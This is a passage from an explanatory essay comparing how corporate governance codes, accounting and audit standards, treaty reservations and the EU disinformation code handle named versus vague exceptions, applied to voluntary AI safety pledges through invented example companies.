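Each year the FRC reads the annual reports of a different sample of about 100 companies that follow the code. The counts below come from the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024), *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) and *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026).

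| Year of review | Companies that disclosed at least one departure |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 |
| 2022 | 73 |
| 2023 | 63 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 25 |
| 2026 | 39 |

The FRC attributes the sharp fall in 2024 mainly to one provision, which asks companies to bring executives' pension contributions into line with those of other staff. When the provision was new, most companies in the sample hadn't done this for all their directors, often because of existing contracts. By 2025 only three companies were still explaining a departure from it. Readers should be able to follow a named exception in this way until it ends, although the figures don't show that disclosure caused the change.

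The rise in 2026 is harder to interpret. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because two random samples of 100 would differ by 14 or more only about one time in 30 if the true rate had stayed the same. But this was the first review under a revised code. The FRC also assessed small companies separately for the first time. They depart from the code slightly more often, and the FRC doesn't say whether the sample included more of them than before.

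These figures count only the departures that companies disclosed. A low number can mean that most companies complied, or that some did not disclose their departures. In 2024 the FRC still found a few undisclosed departures, though far fewer than the year before.

### How good the explanations are

Companies have found it much harder to explain a departure well than to disclose it. For its 2021 guidance, the FRC reviewed a random sample of 100 companies and found 74 cases of non-compliance but only four high-quality explanations. None of the sixteen companies that declared a departure from provision 9 explained it satisfactorily. One wrote only that its non-executive directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively".

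The quality of explanations seems to have improved since, but the regulator still called it inconsistent in November 2026. The accounting firm Grant Thornton reviewed 216 of Britain's 350 largest listed companies in 2025 and found that 69% claimed full compliance (*FTSE 350 Boards Embrace Governance as Compliance Levels Climb*). It rated the explanations of only 29% of the others as good or strong.

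Even a good explanation may describe a questionable practice. The UK code recommends that someone from outside the company help to review the board's performance at least every three years. In its 2025 review, the FRC criticized a company that justified an internal review by saying its anonymous questionnaire would encourage honesty. It then gave a "more robust example" from a company whose outside review had fallen due in 2021. Every year since, a committee had decided that an outside review would be of little use because so many directors had changed. The company had run internal reviews using a third-party survey, and it would choose a method for 2025 during that year. The explanation lets an investor see that the outside review was years overdue and that the company still hadn't promised one.

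European studies reach similar conclusions but offer fewer usable numbers. In 2009 the consultancy RiskMetrics completed a study for the European Commission that examined the explanations of 270 listed companies in 18 countries and surveyed business associations and shareholders, according to *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance*, a summary by GUBERNA, the Belgian institute of directors. Regulators and institutional shareholders widely supported comply or explain, but the study found clear room for better information, as *Europe* (2009), on the blog Corporate Law and Governance, reported. The European Commission's consultation paper *The EU corporate governance framework* (2011) described most explanations as unsatisfactory.

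A newer study for the Commission, *Study on the effectiveness of the framework for corporate governance* (Thomadakis, Sproge and colleagues, 2025), covered ten EU countries and drew on 100 company reports, 96 survey responses and 18 follow-up interviews. All ten countries let listed companies depart from governance recommendations if they explain why, and most of the reports named the code that the company followed. The study concentrated on internal financial controls, so it is better evidence that the rule is widespread than that companies explain themselves well. It recommended that countries modernize their codes in line with the 2014 Recommendation and found no need for a new law.

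### What gives the rule force

Courts have generally not treated governance codes as binding, according to Wymeersch. The law instead enforces the duty to make a statement. In Britain that duty comes from the Listing Rules, so a company takes it on when it lists its shares. In Germany it comes from section 161 of the Stock Corporation Act. Every year, the management board and the supervisory board of a listed company must declare that the company has followed the German code's recommendations over the past year and is still following them, or say which ones it has not followed or is not following, and why. Both boards are therefore responsible for the declaration, which the company must keep on its website.

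A false governance statement can in principle be punished. Thomadakis and colleagues found that countries punish false corporate reporting with fines of up to €10 million for individuals and prison terms of up to eight years, though enforcement varies widely. Wymeersch, who described the law up to mid-2012, had found no case of such punishment for a governance statement.

Shareholders provide the more regular pressure, because they can vote against directors at the annual meeting. Many large investors take voting advice from firms such as ISS. ISS says in *The FRC’s Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024) that its British recommendations often depend on how convincing a company's explanation is. A weak explanation about the chair can therefore lead shareholders to vote against the chair.

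Legislators are another source of pressure. Wymeersch describes how companies were slow to follow the codes on executive pay and several countries then replaced those provisions with binding law. Boards that want to keep a code voluntary therefore have a reason to take it seriously.

### Why companies still prefer to claim full compliance

Under comply or explain, a company that admits a departure has more to do than one that claims full compliance. Wymeersch notes that the EU rule lets a company just state that it follows the whole code. A company that departs from one provision has to write an explanation, defend it to investors and perhaps do so again the next year. This burden resembles the disclosure cost in the example of the four firms, where a high enough cost led a firm with a fairly good record to stay silent. Under comply or explain, the firm can't stay silent, so it may be tempted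 to overstate its compliance.

Companies have told the FRC they worry that shareholders will vote against them if they explain a departure from the code. When it published its new guidance, the FRC (2026) acknowledged that companies, investors and advisers had come to regard departures with suspicion. It believes companies respond by declaring full compliance even when another arrangement would serve their shareholders better.

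It is hard to blame investors entirely for this. If only four explanations in 74 are any good, a reader who distrusts departures will often be right. But boards have little reason to write a careful explanation if investors will mark them down anyway, so each side's behavior justifies the other's. The FRC is trying to break the pattern by asking investors to judge the explanation and not the number of departures. In *Corporate Governance Compliance and Monitoring Systems across the EU*, a survey of every EU country and Norway, the European directors' confederation ecoDa supports wider use of explanations but warns that a large number of them could make companies' governance harder to assess.

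Suspicion also encourages boards to write boilerplate that would fit any company. A board that wants to avoid attention will write that its chair has valuable experience, but the FRC responds that one would expect this of any board member.

Better monitoring could expose both boilerplate and false claims, but much of Europe has had little of it. ecoDa's survey, carried out after the 2014 Recommendation, found that nearly a third of the countries had no monitoring system. Only 15 analyzed the content of governance reports, while others just checked that the reports existed. Private researchers can fill only part of the gap because, as Wymeersch points out, they have no power to investigate whether a company does what it reports.

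### Which supports AI pledges lack

An AI company that signs a voluntary pledge usually has no legal duty to list its exceptions. The nearest equivalent in the AI rules is the gap analysis that the EU suggests to developers who don't rely on its code of practice, and they don't have to publish it. Most pledges also don't set an annual date or a standard place for a statement. Readers may have to work out from a web page or a letter whether a company still accepts the White House commitments.

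Voluntary AI safety pledges also lack shareholders who read the explanations and vote on them. Some AI developers are listed companies, but their shareholders have less reason to study an exception to a safety pledge than an exception to a governance code's rules on the chair. A weak board costs shareholders money, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares in its developer. Nonprofits do some of the FRC's work by publishing scorecards, but no listing rule obliges companies to give them a statement to check.

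Even if lawmakers supplied all of this, the wording of the pledges would remain a problem. Comply or explain works on provisions where a departure is easy to recognize, such as a nine-year limit. A company that assessed no risks during training could still declare that it complied with the Seoul commitments, and so owe no explanation, because signatories promised these assessments only "as appropriate".

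## How accounting and audit treat claims of partial compliance

"Comply or explain" rules allow a company to depart from a code if it names the departure. In the 1990s some companies did the same with international accounting standards, and the standard-setters responded by banning claims of partial compliance.

### "IAS lite"

Accounting standards determine what a company counts as profit or debt, and a note in its accounts tells investors which standards it used. According to O'Reilly's *Accounting policies and changes*, an extract from a guide for executives, some companies, particularly French ones, claimed to follow International Accounting Standards (IAS) with exceptions. They frequently ignored the standard on pensions, and many did not disclose their top managers' pay. The practice became known as "IAS lite" and damaged the standards' reputation.

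David Cairns, a former secretary-general of the committee that wrote the standards, surveyed the accounts of 125 companies that used them. IR Impact's *Standard practice* (2000) reported that some specified exceptions or applied the standards only to certain items. These companies were open about their partial compliance, like Birch, the invented company that names the one provision it rejects. Others claimed full compliance without achieving it. The magazine CFO described a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, based on Cairns's research, which alleged that Nokia claimed full compliance but left out required information on its regional business and its pensions.

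*Acceptance and observance of international accounting standards* (Street, Gray and Bryant, 1999) examined major companies from around the world that claimed to comply with the standards in 1996, and found significant noncompliance. Some companies spread the cost of goodwill (the premium paid for a business above the value of its separate assets) over more than the 20 years allowed, or charged it to reserves. Others left out required details about pensions or the revaluation of property. The study covered only standards revised in one project, so it doesn't show how well companies followed the rest.

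### All the requirements or no claim

In 1997, the International Accounting Standards Committee revised IAS 1, its standard on presenting accounts, so that companies could not describe their accounts as compliant unless they met every requirement of each applicable standard. A company that complies must now say so in "an explicit and unreserved statement".

IFRS 18 replaces IAS 1 for financial years that start on or after 1 January 2027. This rule will remain, but it moves to paragraph 6B of IAS 8, as adopted for the EU in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/338* (2026). New standards have been called IFRS since the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) took over in the early 2000s, but older ones keep their IAS numbers.

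A company can comply with "all the requirements" and still omit a disclosure that is not material, meaning that it wouldn't affect investors' decisions. Each standard also sets its own scope. Most of IFRS 18, for example, does not apply to condensed interim accounts. The word "applicable" does little harm here because each standard specifies when it applies, whereas Cedar, the invented company that follows its pledge "where applicable", decides for itself.

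IAS 8 also lets a company depart from a requirement in "extremely rare circumstances", when following it would make the accounts misleading. The company must identify the standard, describe the treatment it requires, explain why that treatment would be misleading, say what it did instead, and give the financial effect on each affected item. If similar companies comply, this one is presumed to have been able to comply too. A company can't excuse a wrong accounting policy by disclosing it.

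In 2003 the IASB chose a simple test for whether a company had already adopted its standards or was doing so for the first time. A company has adopted them only if its accounts contain an unreserved statement of compliance, and any material departure in accounts with that statement is an error. Some people had argued that a company which complied "except for" named departures should also count. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS 1* (2012), the board rejected this because it would have had to decide how many departures were too many and how serious they could be. It also thought that accepting missing disclosures would undermine efforts to promote full compliance.

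Accounts also call for strictness because one exception can distort the total that investors care about most, a reason that applies less to safety pledges. Suppose a company reports a profit of 100 after leaving out a pension cost of 30. An investor who knows only that the company ignored the pension standard can't work out that the profit should be 70. The provisions of a safety pledge are easier to separate. If Birch doesn't report incidents to the government, its outside tests are unaffected, so readers can learn more from a named exception to a pledge than from one to an accounting standard.

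### What auditors do with "based on"

In October 2002 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) published draft guidance for auditors who meet partial claims. In the IAASB's *Reporting on Compliance with International Financial Reporting Standards* (2002), three kinds of note show that accounts do *not* follow the international standards:

- a claim to comply "except for" a named requirement;
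- a list of the requirements the company used, if it leaves out others that apply;
- a phrase such as "based on" or "comply with the significant requirements of".

The first two are specified partial adherence and the third is unspecified. All three fail, but the draft treats them differently when a company prepares its accounts under national rules and mentions the international standards only in a note. In that case, an "except for" note may mislead if the exception has a large effect that the company doesn't disclose. A "based on" note misleads because it implies compliance without letting readers see how far the accounts fall short.

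A company can lose its clean audit opinion because of a misleading note. The draft includes a sample opinion on accounts described as "substantially in accordance" with the international standards, except for the one on financial instruments. The auditor finds that the accounts give a true and fair view under national rules "except for the inclusion of the reference" to the international standards. The company had named the exception and followed the national rules, but it hadn't disclosed how the exception affected the figures. Auditors may not use vague wording either, so an opinion that accounts are in "substantial compliance" doesn't meet their own standard.

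*Disclosure level and compliance with IASs* (Street and Bryant, 2000) found that companies complied more fully when the audit opinion named the international accounting standards and said that the audit had followed international auditing standards. Companies with US listings or filings also complied more fully. The finding about audit opinions suggests that readers should look for the name of the standards in the auditor's opinion as well as in the company's notes. It doesn't prove that naming the standards improves compliance, because a company that follows them carefully has less to fear from an auditor who names them.

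### The proposal to make companies list every difference

By 2006, some countries had adopted altered versions of the IASB's standards, and companies there described their accounts as following "IFRSs as adopted in" that country. Readers might assume that the differences were small. IASB staff acknowledged in *Reporting compliance with IFRSs* (2006) that the board couldn't stop countries from using the IFRS name, even though it was a trademark. They proposed that any company whose accounts were "based on" the standards should disclose every departure and indicate how much each one mattered.

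This would have made unspecified claims specific. The board agreed in December 2006 and went further than its staff. The IASB's *Reporting Compliance with IFRSs* (2007) would also have required companies to describe how their reported position and performance would have differed under the full standards. A majority confirmed the plan in July 2007, according to IAS Plus' *Annual improvements*, though one member thought regulators should deal with companies outside the standards.

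In March 2009 the staff recommended dropping the proposal. The IASB's *Cover Note* (2009) explains that most people who commented had opposed it, mainly because they thought a standard that acknowledged partial compliance would weaken the requirement for an unreserved statement. The IAASB had also finished its related standard without referring to the disclosure, and an international body of securities regulators had already asked its members to require clear descriptions of the basis for a company's accounts, including how it differed from the IASB's standards. The version of IAS 8 that the EU adopted in 2026 contains no rule like the one proposed.

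The objection partly applies to AI pledges too, since a form with a space for exceptions may make exceptions look normal. But the IASB was protecting a rule that many companies already had to follow in full, while AI pledges typically have no such rule to weaken.

### What an examiner needs before starting

Assurance is an independent examiner's conclusion on whether a claim is true when measured against stated criteria. Under ISAE 3000, the main international standard for assurance outside ordinary audits, an examiner can use criteria only if they have five qualities. Cedar's claim to follow the five provisions of its pledge "where applicable" has only one of these qualities.

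| Quality | What it requires | Cedar's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The criteria help readers make decisions | Passes, because the provisions concern safety |
| Completeness | They leave out nothing that could change those decisions | Fails, because Cedar hasn't said when each provision applies |
| Reliability | Different examiners would reach similar results | Fails, because the same conduct can score 40% or 100% |
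| Neutrality | They don't favor a particular result | Fails if Cedar decides what applied after seeing what happened |
| Understandability | Readers can tell what the conclusion means | Fails, because "Cedar complied" could describe almost any conduct |

An examiner could still establish what Cedar did, but she couldn't determine whether the unreported hospital incident broke the pledge. More access wouldn't help, because no record at Cedar contains the answer.

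Cedar could remove this obstacle by writing down when each provision applies, for example that it reports incidents only if its own staff operate the model. The auditor could then check Cedar's conduct against that rule, and readers could judge whether the rule was any good. If Cedar refused, she could report the facts without a conclusion, in what accountants call an agreed-upon procedures engagement. If she filled in the missing conditions herself, she would be testing a claim that Cedar never made.

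### Banning partial claims or listing exceptions

The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) are a closer parallel to AI pledges than accounting rules are, because investment firms adopt them voluntarily. They cover how a firm calculates and presents its past returns, and are meant to stop it from showing only its best results. Under the CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019), a firm must meet all the applicable requirements across its whole business. A firm that doesn't may not claim to comply "except for" certain requirements, or make any other statement that suggests partial compliance. It also may not describe its calculation method as "consistent" with the standards.

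Before claiming compliance, a firm must have complied for five years, or since it was founded if that is more recent. It must also notify the CFA Institute, the professional body that owns the standards, every year by 30 June. Outside verification is strongly recommended but optional, so a false claim could go unnoticed for some time. The rules separate requirements from recommendations, and firms can choose which recommendations to adopt and keep a record of those they do. If a requirement conflicts with the law, the firm follows the law and discloses the conflict.

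ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, requires an organization to write a statement of applicability. This document marks each control in the standard's annex as adopted or excluded and gives a reason. Controls are specific safeguards, such as restricting who can see sensitive files, and the 2022 edition lists 93 of them. The organization decides which controls it needs, but it can't exclude anything in the main part of the standard, such as the duty to assess risks. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, also requires a statement of applicability and has 38 controls in its annex.

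Applied to the invented pledge, the two designs would give readers very different information.

| Company | If partial claims are banned | If claims need a statement of applicability |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, which accepts everything | Claims to comply | Lists five provisions as adopted |
| Birch, which rejects incident reporting | Can't make a claim | Lists four as adopted and one as excluded, with its reason |
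| Cedar, which follows the pledge "where applicable" | Can't make a claim | Must first decide about each provision |
| Dogwood, which refused to sign | Makes no claim | Makes no claim |

A ban stops Cedar from getting credit for a vague claim, but it also makes Birch look the same as Dogwood. If Birch values the right to claim compliance more than it minds reporting incidents, it will accept the last provision and the ban will improve its conduct. If not, Birch will drop its claim and readers won't hear about the four provisions it follows.

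Bans on claiming partial compliance work best when every requirement suits every company and someone polices the claims, but the main voluntary AI pledges meet neither condition. Palantir had little use for a provision on protecting unreleased models, and no pledge has an equivalent of the CFA Institute, which companies claiming compliance with its standards must notify each year. A statement of applicability, in which a company lists the requirements it applies and justifies those it excludes, would suit these pledges better, perhaps with a short core that no signatory could exclude. It would inform the public only if companies published it.

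### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company has an outside auditor check how it manages AI. The certificate is good evidence that the company has policies, assigned responsibilities, a process for assessing the risks and effects of its AI systems, and internal checks on all of these. It also means that the company has decided whether to apply each of the standard's 38 controls and that the auditor has seen the reasons. A company that had only announced its support for "responsible AI where applicable" could not pass.

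The public usually sees much less than the auditor. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) reports that technology companies often advertise certificates while keeping the audit reports confidential. If a company also keeps its statement of applicability private, its certificate is consistent with 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, combinations of adopted controls. Most of these are implausible, since an auditor would question a company that excluded nearly every control, but the public still can't tell from the certificate alone whether the company excluded any particular one.

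An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the scope written on it, which may be one product or one division. It also doesn't show that a model is safe. The standard concerns how an organization manages AI and sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so a certified company could release a model that crossed a threshold in its own safety framework. However, companies may add their own controls to those in the standard's annex. If a developer added "hold back any model above our threshold until safeguards are in place" and included its most capable models in the scope, the auditor would have to consider whether the developer had followed that control.

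### Outside reviews of AI safety frameworks

Homewood and colleagues propose a more direct check called a compliance review, in which an outside reviewer assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They distinguish it from an adequacy review, in which the reviewer assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risks, so a developer with a very weak framework could pass a compliance review.

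Anthropic and G42 have promised yearly outside compliance reviews, while METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report was closer to an adequacy review.

Finding a suitable reviewer is difficult. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms highly on reputation, risk management and handling secrets, but low on AI expertise. Organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, have the expertise but no experience with compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues, who include METR staff, suggest pairing the two, and METR might get some of this work. Reviewers may also be too lenient to keep their clients, and employees may not speak openly to them.

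Homewood and colleagues warn that when commitments are vague, a reviewer may have to report that it can't determine whether a company complied, or may mark promises as met that almost any conduct would satisfy. Their example is a clause in which Anthropic says it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. They recommend that such clauses instead specify the conditions that trigger consultation.

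A company can also translate its framework into controls that a reviewer can check, and do so before the review. In the paper's example, the goal is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. The controls include naming two employees to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release.

This translation forces a company to choose an interpretation in advance. If OpenAI had turned its table of cybersecurity safeguards into controls before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have had to write down whether the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy. It could still have chosen the more lenient reading, but it would have done so before anyone accused it of a breach. A company that writes its own controls can make them too easy to meet. A reviewer should therefore compare them with the published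 framework, and readers should be able to see them.

Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition for a review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Organization charts, board minutes and public documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| Yardstick | The framework as written | A few controls | A detailed set of controls |
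| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its work | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until more key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

They think a leading company could achieve the first two levels in its first review. The minimalist version would be cheap and would expose few secrets, which matters because giving outsiders access to a developer's systems creates another way for information to leak. But it would do little about unspecified adherence. The reviewer would have to apply phrases such as "as appropriate" without any controls to define them, and the public would learn only that a review had taken place.

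The paper also suggests that reviewers list every commitment that needs a more precise definition. If the company published this list, even a minimalist review would let readers know which of its promises nobody had been able to check.

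## Named exceptions in treaties and in the EU disinformation code

A reviewer who can't tell whether a company kept a hedged promise can do little more than report the problem. The European Court of Human Rights went further with a government in *Belilos v Switzerland*, decided on 29 April 1988. It rejected a Swiss exception as too vague and held Switzerland to the treaty provision it had tried to limit.

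### How governments make exceptions to treaties

A government that wants to join a treaty but dislikes part of it can attach a reservation. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969, in force since 1980), which sets the rules for other treaties, defines a reservation as a statement, "however phrased or named", by which a state tries to exclude or change the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. The state must make it when it signs or joins, so it can't add an exception after someone accuses it of a breach. Birch, the invented company that accepts every provision of its pledge except incident reporting, has made the equivalent of a reservation.

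A depositary, the office that keeps a treaty's official records, normally sends the reservation to the other parties. They have at least twelve months to object, and silence counts as acceptance. A treaty can ban reservations or permit only some. Even if it doesn't mention them, no state may make one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

The European Convention on Human Rights is stricter. Under Article 57, a reservation must concern a particular provision and can extend only as far as a law already in force conflicts with it. The reservation must include a brief statement of that law and may not be "of a general character". Cedar, which follows its pledge "where applicable", would fail all of these tests. To pass, it would have to name provision 4 and describe the reporting practice that falls short of it. Even then, the exception wouldn't cover a worse practice that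 Cedar adopted the following year.

### A fine of 120 francs

In April 1981, 60 or 70 people marched through Lausanne to demand a youth center, without asking for permission. The police reported a student, Marlène Belilos, for taking part. She denied it, and her former husband testified that he had been with her in a café. The city's Police Board, which was not a court, decided that she had marched and fined her 120 Swiss francs. She appealed, but the courts above the board could not fully re-examine the facts, and the cantonal court could not hear witnesses.

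The convention guarantees the right to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. When Switzerland joined in 1974, it declared that it interpreted this right as "intended solely to ensure ultimate control by the judiciary" over the decisions of public authorities. The Swiss courts relied on that declaration when they dismissed her appeals.

Switzerland had named the provision it was limiting and argued that this made the declaration specific. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, because nobody could determine the declaration's exact scope from its wording. It was unclear which kinds of dispute the declaration covered and whether "ultimate control" included the facts of a case. Belilos's complaint depended on the second question. A company that promises to report incidents "as appropriate" leaves the scope of its commitment unclear in roughly the same way.

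The government also said it had meant a review of legal questions only. The judges accepted that its papers from the time clearly showed this concern, but they ruled on "the objective reality of the actual wording". OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex by saying it had meant to require certain safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. That defense would have been hard to sustain under the same approach.

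The declaration's second fault was that it omitted the brief statement of the law. Switzerland replied that it would have had to cite most of the provisions in 26 cantonal codes of criminal procedure and 26 of civil procedure, plus perhaps hundreds of municipal rules, and that such a list would only confuse people. The court held that even serious practical difficulties didn't excuse the omission, because the statement assures other countries that an exception goes no further than the provisions a state has expressly excluded. Later that year Switzerland narrowed its declaration to civil cases and supplied a list of laws.

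After rejecting the declaration, the judges had to decide whether Switzerland was still bound by the convention on this point. They thought it "beyond doubt" that the country was bound, and regarded itself as bound, whether or not its declaration was valid. They then ruled that Belilos had not had the hearing she was entitled to under the convention.

### The same rule applied to a pledge

If readers treated Cedar as the court treated Switzerland, they would disregard "where applicable" in its announcement and hold it to all five provisions. Its failure to report the hospital incident would then be a breach. Under this rule, vague wording would protect Cedar less than a named exception protects Birch.

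But Switzerland wanted to stay in the convention, while Cedar might say it would never have signed without its qualifier. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that advises the UN, dealt with that problem in guidelines it finished in 2011. Under the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), a state must word its reservation so that others can understand it and assess whether it fits the treaty's purpose, and should give its reasons if possible. An invalid reservation has no legal effect, even if nobody objects to it. The state then stays bound by the treaty without the reservation, unless it has made clear that it would not accept the treaty on those terms, which it may do at any time.

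The guidelines aren't binding, but their default would work well for a pledge. A company whose qualifier was invalid would have to accept the whole text, name its exceptions or leave. In each case, readers would know which provisions, if any, the company accepted. A pledge's organizers could adopt this default without a court by writing into the text that an exception counts only if it names a provision.

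The rule would strike out Cedar's exception but leave hedges in the pledge itself, such as "as appropriate" in the joint text of the Seoul commitments. Article 57 similarly targets the exceptions that states add, while the convention has vague phrases of its own, such as the right to a hearing within a "reasonable time". The court has given those phrases meaning by applying them in many cases.

### Objections without a court

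The UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women, known as CEDAW, forbids reservations that are incompatible with its object and purpose, but judges rarely get to rule on sweeping exceptions. Its expert committee can criticize a reservation but can't strike it out, and states can opt out of having their disputes go to the International Court of Justice.

When Saudi Arabia ratified CEDAW in 2000, it declared that it had no obligation to observe any term that contradicted Islamic law, but it didn't list those terms. This general exception might have removed almost anything, depending on how the Saudi authorities read the treaty and Islamic law. Saudi Arabia also made two named exceptions, one about equal rights over children's nationality and the other about taking disputes to an international court, and readers could see exactly what these removed.

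Sweden, Germany and other European governments objected, but Saudi Arabia kept the reservation for more than two decades. An ordinary objection has little effect on the reserving state. Under the Vienna rules, if the objecting state still accepts the treaty relationship, the disputed provisions don't apply between the two countries to the extent of the reservation. That can harm the reserving state in a trade treaty, where each side loses a benefit. Under CEDAW, Sweden owes its duties to women in Sweden, and it won't start discriminating against them in response to Saudi Arabia's reservation.

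Some states became more specific. Mauritania joined in 2001 and accepted every part of the convention that was consistent with Islamic law and its own constitution, which is very close to Cedar's announcement. Several European governments objected. In 2014 Mauritania replaced the general reservation with exceptions to two named provisions, on family benefits and on marriage. The objections may have contributed, but the change came thirteen years after Mauritania joined, and its government may have had other reasons.

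### A code with a list of exceptions

The EU's disinformation code is closer to an AI pledge than either treaty is, because companies join it voluntarily and may leave. The first version, from 2018, was a self-regulatory code for online platforms and advertisers. In a 2020 assessment, the European Commission found that signatories applied this version inconsistently and that it lacked common indicators for measuring their progress.

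The 2022 version is much more detailed. *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, by Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit that has itself signed the code, counts 44 commitments and 128 measures, many of which require signatories to answer set questions and report set figures. For each service, a company files a subscription document listing the commitments and measures it accepts and explaining why it leaves out the rest. A platform can therefore choose among more than a hundred measures, whereas xAI had only three chapters to choose from when it signed one chapter of the EU's AI code.

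The exceptions also appear in the companies' regular reports, where readers are likely to look for them. One measure concerns giving independent auditors access to a platform's data on disinformation and advertising revenue. In its March 2026 report, TikTok wrote that it "did not subscribe to this measure" and pointed to its subscription document. Readers could find this out from the report, whereas the Brennan Center had to write to the signatories of the White House pledge to get such information.

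### What the platforms dropped

The platforms revised their choices shortly before the code gained legal weight. The European Commission published the new subscription documents on 22 January 2025. The Commission says it endorsed the text on 13 February as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Since 1 July 2025, signatories have had to undergo a yearly independent audit of whether they keep their commitments.

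Democracy Reporting International compared the choices of eleven services. These eight made the largest cuts or dropped the most notable measures:

| Service | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Among those dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | All fact-checking, and media literacy |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | All fact-checking |
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | Outside audits of its reports |
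| Google Search | 70 | 55 | All fact-checking |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | All fact-checking |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | All political advertising |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | All political advertising, and some fact-checking |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | Funding a body to vet researchers |

Across all eleven services, total subscriptions fell 31%, from 845 to 581. That figure understates the change because the platforms kept most of the measures in the three parts of the code that concern its own administration, such as its website, task force and monitoring. Excluding those measures, the average number of subscriptions per service fell 44%, from 44.5 to 24.8. By 2025, more than half of the measures an average service had accepted were about running the code.

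An AI developer can respond to enforcement by making vaguer promises, but these platforms had to fill in a list, and they mostly responded by making fewer promises. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" and complained that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too open to interpretation. The same terms might have suited a company that had no auditor. Politics probably also contributed to the cuts. Two weeks before the documents were published, Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's US fact-checking program.

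The platforms' conduct may also have changed less than their documents did. *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), found that some platforms were formally abandoning commitments they had ignored for years, while still presenting themselves as signatories. For those platforms, the new documents turned breaches into named exceptions. This gave readers a more accurate picture, but only if they checked which commitments a signatory had dropped.

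### Reasons that outsiders could check

Democracy Reporting International considered most of the platforms' reasons vague or insufficient. It could show what was wrong with several of them because each was given for a particular measure. LinkedIn dropped fact-checking, saying it was out of proportion to the platform's risks, but its own risk assessment rated election misinformation a "high" risk and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its safeguards. Google said it had other tools for judging whether information was accurate but didn't name them in the document.

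Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising because they don't allow political ads. This is a better reason, but a platform with a ban still has to decide which ads are political. Democracy Reporting International had found political actors getting around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. TikTok replaced the measures it dropped with a promise to "endeavour" to keep publishing enforcement figures.

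Two platforms qualified the commitments they kept. TikTok will uphold its remaining fact-checking commitments only if other signatories with similar services do the same. Outsiders can largely check this condition because the other platforms' choices are public, whereas Anthropic's duties to delay a model depend on its own assessment of its rivals. Meta warned that it may leave by writing that it would continue to assess whether the fact-checking chapter applied to Facebook and Instagram, but the measures it accepted remain on its list until it does.

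### What auditors have found so far

The disinformation code entered the audits only in their third cycle, for 2025–2026, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Scott and Jahangir (2026) noted in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that platforms were still publishing that year's documents on 1 December 2026. It is therefore too early to count overall how many platforms kept the commitments they chose.

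A separate code on hate speech became subject to audits a year earlier. Five of its seven signatory platforms included the results in their 2025 audit reports. TikTok hadn't yet included its commitments, and X didn't report on each of its commitments separately. So even a legal duty to be audited didn't immediately produce a result for every commitment.

Audits of platforms' compliance with the DSA as a whole have mostly been positive. KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditing firms, counted 79% positive opinions in the second year, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative, down from 11% negative a year earlier. Platforms may have improved, but auditors also have some freedom to choose their own criteria. Annabell, in *DSA Audits*, compared eight reports on one duty, the labeling of paid posts by influencers, and found that the auditors measured different things and defined compliance differently.

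The platforms also choose their auditors. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, wrote a fairly critical report with negative opinions on some of the subjects the Commission was investigating, and X then replaced the firm. Only two of the nineteen services with two rounds of reports had changed auditors, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025). One replacement doesn't prove that X was punishing criticism, but other auditors could conclude that it was.

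An auditor can also reject a company's reasons for an exception if the company has stated them. In 2026 Pornhub again refused to verify the age of everyone on its site, arguing that this would push people toward less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that the auditor, FTI, rejected this argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

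A platform that signs up to fewer measures has fewer commitments to break. Microsoft Advertising could meet all its commitments under the code by keeping 21 measures, while a rival that kept 90 out of 96 could get a worse result. EUbusiness reports that "full adherence" to the code may count as an appropriate way to reduce risk under the DSA, but it is unclear from that phrase alone whether Bing could claim full adherence by keeping the 33 measures it chose.

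EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group that has long doubted the code, makes the more basic complaint that the code doesn't define success or failure. Signatories report how many labels they attached and how many accounts they banned. But a platform could carry out every measure on its list, and its auditor could confirm this, while disinformation reached as many people as before.

### What each system needed

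| | Human rights convention | CEDAW | Disinformation code |
|---|---|---|---|
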